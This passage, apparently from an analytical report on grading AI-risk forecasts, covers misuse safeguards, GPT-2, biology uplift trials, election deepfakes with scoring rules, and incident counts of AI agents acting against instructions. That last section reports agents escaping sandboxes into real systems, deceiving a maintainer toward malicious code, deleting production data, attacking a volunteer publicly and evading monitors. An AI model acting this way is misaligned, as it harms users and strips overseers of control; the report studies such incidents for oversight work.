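In early 2027, attacks fell by 30 in group A, which had the protection, and by 4 in group B, which did not, so the protection apparently prevented about 26 attacks. If the attackers had lost interest, attacks should have fallen by similar amounts in both groups. However, some attackers may have moved from group A to group B, in which case the comparison overstates the protection's effect.

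Records of blocked attempts are useful too, but a blocked attempt isn't the same as a prevented disaster. A rough estimate is:

harm prevented = blocked attempts × share that would have succeeded × harm per success × share that didn't find the same help elsewhere

If a company blocks 1,000 requests, 2% of which would have led to successful attacks costing $500,000 each, and half of the users got the same help elsewhere, the company prevented about $5 million of harm. The availability of help elsewhere can matter a lot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a service for biologists that automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

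These tests also show what evidence would count against someone who says that a safeguard prevented the harm.

| What we should see if the safeguard prevented the harm | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| More harm where the safeguard was missing or late | Equally little harm there |
| More harm after someone removes the safeguard | No change |
| People who tried and failed | Hardly anyone tried |
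| A safeguard in place before the predicted harm was due | The safeguard came later |
| Blocked users who couldn't get similar help elsewhere | They got it and still did no harm |

If nobody has looked for any of this evidence, the grade should be "untested", and the warning should count as neither a success nor a false alarm. A forecaster who attributes every failed prediction to prevention will accumulate many untested warnings, which is a poor record even if none of them is clearly wrong.

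### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly convincing paragraphs, but kept the largest version private. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It did not estimate how much of this misuse would occur or how likely it was. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

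Either the staged release prevented misuse or the model wasn't useful enough to misuse on a large scale, and those nine quiet months fit both explanations equally well. The better test came after November, when OpenAI removed the safeguard, though two Brown University graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August. Nobody has traced a well-known wave of fraud or propaganda to GPT-2.

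Suppose someone who credits the staged release would have expected a 50% chance of a wave of misuse in the year after the full release, and someone who thinks the model was too weak would have expected 5%. A year with no observed wave favours the second view by a factor of only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. If half of all such waves would have gone unnoticed, the factor drops to 0.975/0.75, or 1.3.

A defender could reply that the delay gave people time to prepare. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but said this wasn't accurate enough to use alone. Supporting the defence would require evidence that websites used such tools in 2020 and caught a significant amount of GPT-2 text with them.

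Later models were misused in the kinds of ways OpenAI had feared. Anthropic found that an app studio had used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* also mentions Russian state media using Claude to write propaganda disguised as independent reporting.

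OpenAI's 2019 announcement looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, or at best an overestimate, but as a warning about machine-written text in general it was right about the mechanism and several years early. Nobody can calculate its error in magnitude because OpenAI didn't say how much misuse it expected.

### AI and biological weapons

In the biological threat model, AI will help people without much training make a dangerous pathogen. Researchers in this field use "uplift" to mean how much better someone does with AI than without it.

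The AI Futures Project counted the companies' raised risk levels in this prediction's favour, but those levels are partly a precaution. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The evidence for its newest models is no longer clear, so it added stronger safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. The prediction is harder to grade because the companies introduced more capable models and stronger safeguards at about the same time.

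Randomised trials give more direct evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Half could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, and half could use only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) makes the same comparison for work done entirely on computers. The biology part of the study by Gupta and colleagues involved 139 of its 527 participants, and the experts who graded their written plans didn't know who had used AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller planning trial comparing the company's new model with an existing one, Kimi K3.

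| Study | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | 5.2% completed the main tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang | Computer | About 4 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written plans | No material uplift in biology |
| Reflection | Written plans | 9 of 10 scored zero with Beam, 8 of 10 with Kimi K3 |

The laboratory trial is especially useful for grading because the researchers had turned off the models' safety filters, so it tested what AI could do for novices without that safeguard. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. Those forecasts were about five times the actual rate for the AI group and nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group.

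It is less clear that they were wrong about uplift. They expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely (27/12), which falls within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the main tasks, so the trial couldn't measure the ratio precisely. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. After combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

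The contrast with the computer tasks suggests that laboratory skill was the main obstacle, but wrong advice from the models may also have contributed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials for one task, of whom 12 (21%) completed it. The notebooks showed that only 29 had actually used an approach that could work, so up to 41% of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

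More uplift wouldn't increase attacks proportionally, since few people want to carry one out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a large human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. After seeing the 2025 results, most slightly lowered their estimates for 2028.

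No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, and in September 2026 *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) still described effective weapons of this kind as something to prepare for. That month, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research on dangerous viruses or toxins. By Anthropic's account, Claude gave at least some help in every case, although *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) introduced them as five chats that Anthropic had blocked. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests that first drew attention to one group and limited another researcher to its weakest models. In the other three cases, the filters largely let the work through, and Anthropic banned accounts later.

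Experts also disagree about what the scientists were doing. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the cases before publication, told The New York Times that they showed state-sponsored weapons developers at work. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder that nobody could tell from this evidence whether the research had any link to a weapons programme. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. A grader shouldn't count these cases as five prevented attacks, or even five attempted ones.

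| Claim | Grade so far |
|---|---|
| AI will know enough biology to be useful to novices | Correct, on computer tasks |
| AI will greatly improve novices' laboratory work | Probably an overestimate for mid-2025 models, untested for current ones |
| Someone will carry out an AI-assisted attack | None known, but most forecasts gave it a low yearly probability |
| Safeguards have prevented attacks | Little support for 2025, untested for 2026 |

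The last grade is low for 2025 because even models without safety filters gave novices only modest help in the laboratory, so the filters probably didn't have many novice attacks to prevent. Users could also turn to more permissive models when Claude refused them, and no known attack came from those either. Both arguments are weaker for 2026, because the models have improved and trained scientists may get more out of them than novices do. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models could test the claim for novices by comparing groups with safeguarded AI, unsafeguarded AI and no AI. If the unsafeguarded group did far better than the other two, the case for prevention would be much stronger. If all three did about equally well, warners could no longer credit safeguards with keeping novices from succeeding.

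## Election deepfakes, 2024 to 2026, graded step by step

Threat models about elections are easier to grade than those about biological attacks, because elections happen on known dates and officials publish the results. At the start of 2024, almost three billion people were due to vote over the next two years, and many observers feared that *deepfakes* would mislead voters. Deepfakes are AI-made images, recordings or videos of people doing or saying things they never did. In this threat model, the mechanism is the use of deepfakes in a campaign, and the consequence is a change in how people vote or who wins.

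### What forecasters predicted

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the world's most severe short-term risk in its *Global Risks Report 2024*. It wrote that over the next two years, false information "will present one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process". The Forum attributed much of its concern to AI, which could let bad actors flood the world with false stories and widen political divides. It didn't say how many votes or elections this would affect, or how likely that was.

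Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had predicted much milder effects. When Meta released its language model LLaMA in 2023, they wrote that it would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation. They argued that AI makes false content cheaper to create but not to distribute, which is the hard part. They restate this forecast in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

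The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, published a third forecast on 29 May 2024, five weeks before the UK general election. According to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024), the researchers had looked at 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, and found AI-enabled interference in 19. They cautioned against fears that AI would directly affect results, but thought AI could damage trust in elections. Horton (2024) reports in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* that they urged British regulators to act before the vote.

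The Turing researchers had an easier task than the other two, because by late May they already knew that people were using AI fakes in elections.

### What researchers counted in 2024

After most of the year's elections, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases on WIRED magazine's list of AI use. For each one, they judged whether the maker meant to deceive and estimated what similar deceptive content would have cost without AI. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters.

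The other 39 were deceptive, including four financial scams that used politicians' faces. In every case, someone could have made something similar for a few hundred dollars at most by hiring a video editor or voice actor. One video on the list turned out to feature a hired actor and wasn't made with AI. The News Literacy Project also found seven times as many "cheap fakes", which are made without AI, as AI-made fakes in the US campaign. In Bangladesh, the ratio was over 20 to 1.

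Kapoor and Narayanan were grading their own forecast, and another reader might have classified some cases differently. Their list probably also missed many fakes. A separate list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, although it started in September 2023, and both counts are far too small to be called a flood.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election, and 11 more in the French and European Parliament elections combined. They concluded that AI fakes hadn't meaningfully affected any of these results, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). In written evidence to the UK Parliament, the institute said AI had so little effect on the 2024 results because there was much less misleading AI content than ordinary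 false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

The US election had more viral examples, including bot farms posing as American voters, but the technology news site DIGIT reports that the Turing researchers found no evidence of a measurable effect on the result there either. The best-known American case was a January 2024 phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the call took 20 minutes and $1 to make, and that it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. AI also didn't drive the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

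A lack of evidence that AI changed votes is weaker than evidence that it didn't. To measure an effect, researchers would need to know who saw a deepfake and how they would otherwise have voted, and social media companies hold much of the relevant data. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, repeats the Turing researchers' call for platforms to hand over data on harmful campaigns. Small effects are especially hard to rule out. In 2000, 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidency, and no poll could detect a shift that small.

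### The Slovak recording

People who believe a deepfake has already changed an election usually mean Slovakia's in September 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the election. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that tens of thousands of people heard it. Šimečka's party then lost to Robert Fico's.

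The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated flatly that the fake had "swung" the election. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the fake played a key role by energising disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative because little data was available. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, doubt this account. They point to conditions that had already made Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation, and to the politicians who spread it. Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court with over 10,000 Telegram followers, was among those who posted the recording.

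In the official results, Fico's party finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Šimečka's. Each person who switched from Šimečka's party to Fico's would have widened the gap by two votes, so the recording would have needed to switch about 74,000 people to account for the lead. If only tens of thousands heard it, nearly all of them would have had to switch. The true audience may have been larger, since the recording also spread by chain email, but the recording almost certainly didn't decide which party came first. It could still have moved some votes, or even a seat or two, but nobody has measured that.

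The Slovak election came before the World Economic Forum's warning, so it can't confirm that warning. But it came after Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast about LLaMA, so a good study showing a large effect would count against that forecast.

### Placing the forecasts and the outcome

The four categories below are based on published evidence, because a fake could in principle change a very close result without anyone being able to tell. Each year's grade is the highest category that any election reached that year.

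| Category | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| **0: no notable use** | No confirmed AI fake reached a wide audience |
| **1: use without measurable effect** | Confirmed cases, but no credible study finds that they changed votes |
| **2: measurable effect on votes in a contest** | A credible study finds changed votes, but the same winner |
| **3: a result changed** | A credible study finds that someone else would have won |

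On the evidence so far, 2024 is in category 1. Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast also belongs there, because they expected people to use AI but not to transform elections with it. The Turing Institute's forecast is in the same category.

The World Economic Forum's forecast is harder to categorize. The Forum warned of one of the biggest ever challenges to democracy. Fakes with no measurable effect could hardly be that, so the warning implies at least category 2, and a stricter reader would put it in 3. The warning also covered false information of every kind, so this grade applies only to the part about AI-made fakes. None of the three forecasts belongs in category 0, but the table includes an imaginary *denier* who predicted no notable use.

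The three thresholds have weights of 1, 2 and 4, and α is 0.75, so the penalty for a miss is three times the penalty for a false alarm. These numbers were chosen after the outcome was known, so the table also gives the FIRM penalties for other values of α.

| Forecast | Category | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, strict reading | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
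| World Economic Forum, loose reading | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alan Turing Institute | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaginary denier | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

On the strict reading, the Forum and the denier get the same penalties as the warner and the sceptic in the earlier example of AI agents, so the Forum again does better than the denier only when α is above 6/7. On the loose reading, it does better when α is above 2/3. But the real sceptics did better than the Forum at every α below 1, even when a miss counts as a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, and they would with any positive weights.

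The sceptics' perfect scores are a little less impressive for two reasons. At α = 0.99, forecasting category 1 means putting the chance of a measurable effect at 1% or less, and neither Kapoor and Narayanan nor the Turing researchers claimed to be that sure. The scores also depend on nobody finding an effect later. If a new study showed that a deepfake had moved votes in some 2024 contest without changing the winner, the sceptics' penalty at α = 0.75 would rise from 0 to 1.5, and the Forum's would fall to 1 on the strict reading and 0 on the loose one.

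### Adding probabilities

The RPS requires a probability for each threshold, and none of these forecasters published any. The figures below are guesses at what their words could have meant, with a high and a low reading for each.

| Forecast | Notable use | Measurable effect or worse | Result changed | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, high | 98% | 80% | 40% | 0.80 |
| World Economic Forum, low | 98% | 40% | 15% | 0.18 |
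| Kapoor and Narayanan, high | 80% | 20% | 5% | 0.08 |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, low | 95% | 5% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Alan Turing Institute, high | 100% | 20% | 5% | 0.04 |
| Alan Turing Institute, low | 100% | 5% | 1% | 0.003 |
| Imaginary denier | 20% | 3% | 1% | 0.64 |

The Forum's penalties come almost entirely from the two thresholds that the outcome didn't reach, and the denier's from the lowest one.

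Every reading of the sceptics in this table scores better than every reading of the Forum, but a defender could propose a milder reading of the Forum. A risk can rank first for severity and still be unlikely, as a nuclear war would. If the Forum meant only a 25% chance of a measurable effect and a 5% chance of a changed result, its RPS would be 0.07, slightly better than the high reading of Kapoor and Narayanan. This reading improves the score by treating the warning as a much weaker claim than "will present one of the biggest ever challenges".

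One year is also weak evidence about who forecasts better. The high reading of Kapoor and Narayanan gives category 1 a 60% chance, while the Forum's high reading gives it 18% and its low reading gives it 58%. The category 1 outcome therefore favours Kapoor and Narayanan by a factor of 3.3 over the Forum's high reading, but barely favours them over the low one.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI far more in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted ads made at least partly with AI and estimated what sponsors had spent to show them. The project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and its later update give the May figures, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the September figures. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*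 (2026) gives the figures for October and for 2024.

| Count | AI ads | Spending | Ads that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 campaign | | Under $50,000 | |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | 27% |

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to a count published after the election (Deck, 2026).

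From May to October, labelled ads rose from about 16 to 59, while unlabelled ads rose from about 17 to 161. The true share with a label is probably lower than 27%, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for labels, which misses unlabelled ads. No federal law requires a label, and only 30 states have some kind of rule.

The total includes a lot of harmless material. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, notes that some ads used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others were plainly deepfakes. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-made James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech that Talarico never gave. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, reports that another group's ad, in which a fake Talarico sang about transgender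 children, got millions of views.

Talarico won, and *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) draws the conclusion in its title. But the win doesn't measure the effect of the ads, since Talarico might have won by more without them. Republican sponsors paid for 81% of the AI ads in the October count and their party then lost heavily, but that doesn't show whether the ads worked either. The ads might have won the party a few votes in a bad year, or lost it some, given that 95% of likely voters in one survey called it unacceptable to fake a video of an opponent.

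Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the ad's effect yet. Researchers could estimate it by comparing similar neighbouring counties where different television stations showed different ads. To find what AI added, they would also have to show some people a conventional attack ad that made the same claim.

For now the midterms belong in category 1, like 2024. The two-year period of the World Economic Forum's original forecast ended in January 2026, so the midterms don't count for or against it. Anyone who defends the warning as right but early would have to accept a new forecast of category 2 or 3 for 2026, and at α = 0.75 its provisional penalty would again be 0.5 or 1.5. In late 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they didn't expect better technology to make AI disinformation more effective. The provisional penalty for that new forecast is 0.

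### Small or early

The two years get the same grade, although spending rose more than 3,000-fold, because the four categories mostly measure the consequence. Spending measures the mechanism, which is how much campaigns used AI-made ads, and a campaign can buy airtime without changing anyone's mind. Most of the $187 million paid for showing the ads rather than making them, and showing them would have cost about as much if actors and editors had made them. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI doesn't make distribution cheaper. Some of the money presumably also replaced spending on ordinary ads.

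A grader who wants to record the growth should give the mechanism its own scale, for example with thresholds at $100,000, $10 million and $1 billion. The 2024 campaign falls below $100,000 and the 2026 campaign above $10 million. This scale covers only paid ads, so it leaves out the fake Biden call and the false images of Taylor Swift fans that Donald Trump shared in 2024. AI use as a whole therefore probably grew by much less than a factor of 3,000.

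The warnings of 2024 now look early about how much campaigns would use AI, but they still seem to have overstated the effect on votes. If that effect had grown in proportion to spending, a shift of only 0.001 percentage points in 2024 would have become 3 points in 2026, enough to decide many close races. Either the effect in 2024 was even smaller, or it doesn't grow in proportion to spending, or researchers haven't found it yet. They may still find it, since the election was only a month ago, but each well-studied election without an effect will make it harder to argue that the harm is merely delayed.

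Deepfakes could also do harm without changing votes. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, told Rogelberg that voters may stop believing anything, and the Forum had also warned of wider political divides. These predictions need their own measure, such as a yearly survey of trust in elections, and a way to separate the effects of the fakes from the effects of alarm about them. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, argues that alarmist talk about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy.

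A new warning, reported by Javaid (2026) in *Postmortem of AI ads*, is that the data AI companies gathered during these campaigns will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. Anyone who expects this to change votes could write down a forecast now to grade later, such as a 20% chance that by the end of 2029 a credible study finds that AI-made ads moved the margin in a 2028 statewide race by at least one percentage point.

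## AI agents acting against instructions, graded step by step

Under this threat model, capable AI agents will pursue goals against their operators' wishes, hide what they are doing, and in the extreme case escape human control. Nobody keeps an official count of agents that disobey their operators, so graders have to use social media posts, company disclosures and lists kept by a few researchers.

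In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a version of this threat model in *AI Loss of Control Risk* by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026). They define loss of control as a state in which the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". A month later Milli Chronicle's *Reports of deceptive behaviour in advanced digital systems surge* (2026) quoted a warning that today's agents are like slightly untrustworthy junior employees, but in six to 12 months might be "extremely capable senior employees scheming against you".

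That article was about *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In it, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) wrote that current misbehaviour could develop into scheming with "potentially catastrophic consequences". In August, after agents had broken into other companies' systems, IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* said "more significant incidents" were likely.

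| Version | Mechanism | Magnitude | Consequence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, February | An AI system departs from its authorised limits | Not stated | Operators can't stop or undo the results | None |
| Milli Chronicle, March | Agents scheme against the people they work for | Not stated | Not stated | September 2026 to March 2027 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues, spring | Agents scheme strategically | "Potentially catastrophic" | Not stated | None |
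| IAPS, August | Developers fail to contain their agents | "More significant" than before | Not stated | None |

None of these gives a number, and the only one with a deadline is conditional. Carlsmith's fourth step is easier to grade because it specifies a trillion dollars of damage, but its deadline is 2070.

The mechanism also combines several claims that can be true separately. An agent can exceed its instructions openly, or lie about a task without exceeding them. It can also do both only to finish its assigned job, with no lasting goal of its own. Of these, the US government's definition of a control incident requires only that the agent exceed its instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026; "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) defines a control incident as "significant uninstructed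 actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it.

### Three severity scales

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grades incidents on two axes in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and *deception* is what it did to avoid detection. Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the task's bounds, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or an effort to shut them down.

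These tiers are clearly ordered, and scoring the axes separately lets a grader record that an agent went far but did little to hide it. But neither axis measures harm. An agent that read a forbidden file and one that wiped a hospital's records could be in the same tier if the same routine check would have caught both.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) does include harm. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios and compared them by severity and by *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. It arrived at three bands:

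- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Apollo calls the taxonomy approximate rather than numerically precise. The lower boundary is still usable because it refers to an existing government threshold. The upper boundary leaves a gap, because an event in which humanity survives but permanently loses power is too lasting for the middle band and not deadly enough for the top one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) avoids this gap by distinguishing cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible".

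The scale from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues has the most levels and is the hardest to apply. Its seven warning signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuing the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour.

| Level | Main criteria | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs anywhere | |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Setting |
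| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign | Setting, frequency |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across real uses; two or more signs together; signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated | Frequency, number of signs |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm | Frequency, number of signs, concealment, harm |
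| 5 | Controls and corrections fail, with harm at scale | Control, harm |

Suppose an agent deletes one person's photo collection. The incident is isolated, which suggests Level 2, but the harm is measurable, which suggests Level 4. The table joins many of its criteria with "and/or", so a grader can't tell whether meeting one of them is enough. The signs also overlap. If an agent lies to hide unauthorised access, that one act might count as three signs, namely deceiving, scheming and acquiring resources.

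In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma's much simpler test for moving from Level 3 to Level 4 is whether people can still reverse the situation. That would make a good threshold, but the criteria listed for Level 4 don't require irreversibility, and plenty of measurable harm is easy to reverse.

### What people have counted

METR's list has 44 incidents. Eighteen come from its own evaluations, 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Twenty-five involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

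The 25 out of 44 isn't a rate, because METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own evaluations and listed only the most interesting ones. The list is better evidence of the worst behaviour anyone has documented. Some incidents came close to what an agent would need to set up a small unauthorised copy of itself, but METR judges that the agents' observed abilities fell well short of keeping such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down.

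Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for incidents in ordinary use. They collected posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 in which people shared their conversations with AI systems through screenshots or links. One language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, and a second scored the rest from 0 to 9.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Passed the first filter | 183,420 |
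| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 698 |

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. None scored 9, and the researchers found no catastrophic case. The score depends on both severity and how convincing the evidence is, so a fully documented but minor incident gets about a 6.

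Most of the harm was small or easy to undo, with some exceptions. One agent deleted a company's production systems, which held two and a half years of student work, and another emptied a user's whole drive. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund gave away about $270,000 after a stranger asked for a small sum. An internal tool at Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage.

The researchers say incompetence might explain these cases better than scheming. In the incident with the highest score, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. This was more clearly strategic but did less damage. The best evidence of the mechanism and the best evidence of harm therefore came from different incidents.

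*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews more serious cases that followed in the summer. In July, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days before Hugging Face contained them. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations across six of the runs. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that agents had taken 17 unsanctioned actions during its tests. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

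The Institute for Security and Technology also describes a smaller case at OpenAI. An internal model got out of its sandbox to post results on a public website, although it was instructed to post them only on Slack, a workplace chat service. After the summer's disclosures, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. By late September OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July, as Parekh reported in *AI* (2026).

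### Problems with the counts

Reported incidents could rise fivefold without agents becoming any more disobedient, if people used them five times as much. Several popular new agents came out during the study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people were simply posting more, and found that posts passing the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. General chatter about AI is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, but they accept that heavier use or better reporting could.

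Tornado records have a similar problem. The number of tornadoes recorded in the United States each year rose greatly after 1950, largely because more spotters and better radar picked up weak ones that were once missed. Counts of strong tornadoes, which are harder to overlook, show no comparable rise. A grader can apply the same check to AI by counting severe incidents separately. If better reporting were the only change, most of the new reports should be minor and the severe share should fall. A steady or rising severe share would suggest that something else had changed too.

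The later counts don't show steady growth. According to the Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (IT之家, 2026), the centre counted 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 so far in 2026. An OECD database summarised the July figure under the headline *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). But 306 is slightly below the 319 incidents of February and March, and the count nearly doubled in July partly because June was low. The centre may also have changed its method between the earlier and later counts, which would make them hard to compare.

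Two of the summer's investigations did record how many runs they covered. Anthropic counted six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. CyberScoop reports 10 out of 122 for the British tests, or about one in 12. The British rate is almost 2,000 times higher, even though one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, was involved in both. The British testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and they counted a wider range of behaviour. Neither rate measures how often agents misbehave in an ordinary office.

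AI graders add another source of error. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested their grader, Claude Opus 4.6, on 52 posts that two people had also scored. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Agreement was 0.77 between the model and the human consensus, and 0.70 between the two people.

That is a good result, but real incidents are rare among the posts, and 52 examples are too few to show how the grader handles rare events. Only 895 of the 183,420 posts, about 0.5%, scored 5 or more. If the grader wrongly passed 0.2% of all posts, it would have produced about 370 false reports, or 41% of the 895. METR also uses a Claude model, Opus 4.7, as its grader, and seven of its 44 incidents come from Anthropic's report on that model.

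All these sources probably miss many incidents. Someone has to notice the behaviour, recognise it as unusual and be free to post about it, and many professional developers aren't free to. Software developers still posted most of the cases that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recorded in 2026 (Eastern Eye, 2026), so the centre may miss even more of what happens in other kinds of work. Companies know more, but IAPS notes that no federal rule requires them to report internal incidents, and the government's October guidance is voluntary. First accounts can also leave out a lot. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported new details from OpenAI, including that its agents had cooperated with one another before the attack on Hugging Face.

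In late September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of incidents, most of which weren't known to have caused harm. Marcus asked about the others. Parekh quotes the same report's description of the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known".

The absence of known incidents is stronger evidence about some steps of the threat model than others. A months-long power cut would be hard to hide, so the lack of any known national-scale disaster is strong evidence that none has happened. Incidents in which an agent defeats its monitors are harder to discover. If investigators would discover only 20% of them, they would have an 80% chance of finding nothing even if one had occurred. Finding nothing would therefore favour "none" over "one" by a factor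 of only 1/0.8, or 1.25. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) makes the related argument that people's ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

### A grade for each step

| Step | Evidence by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
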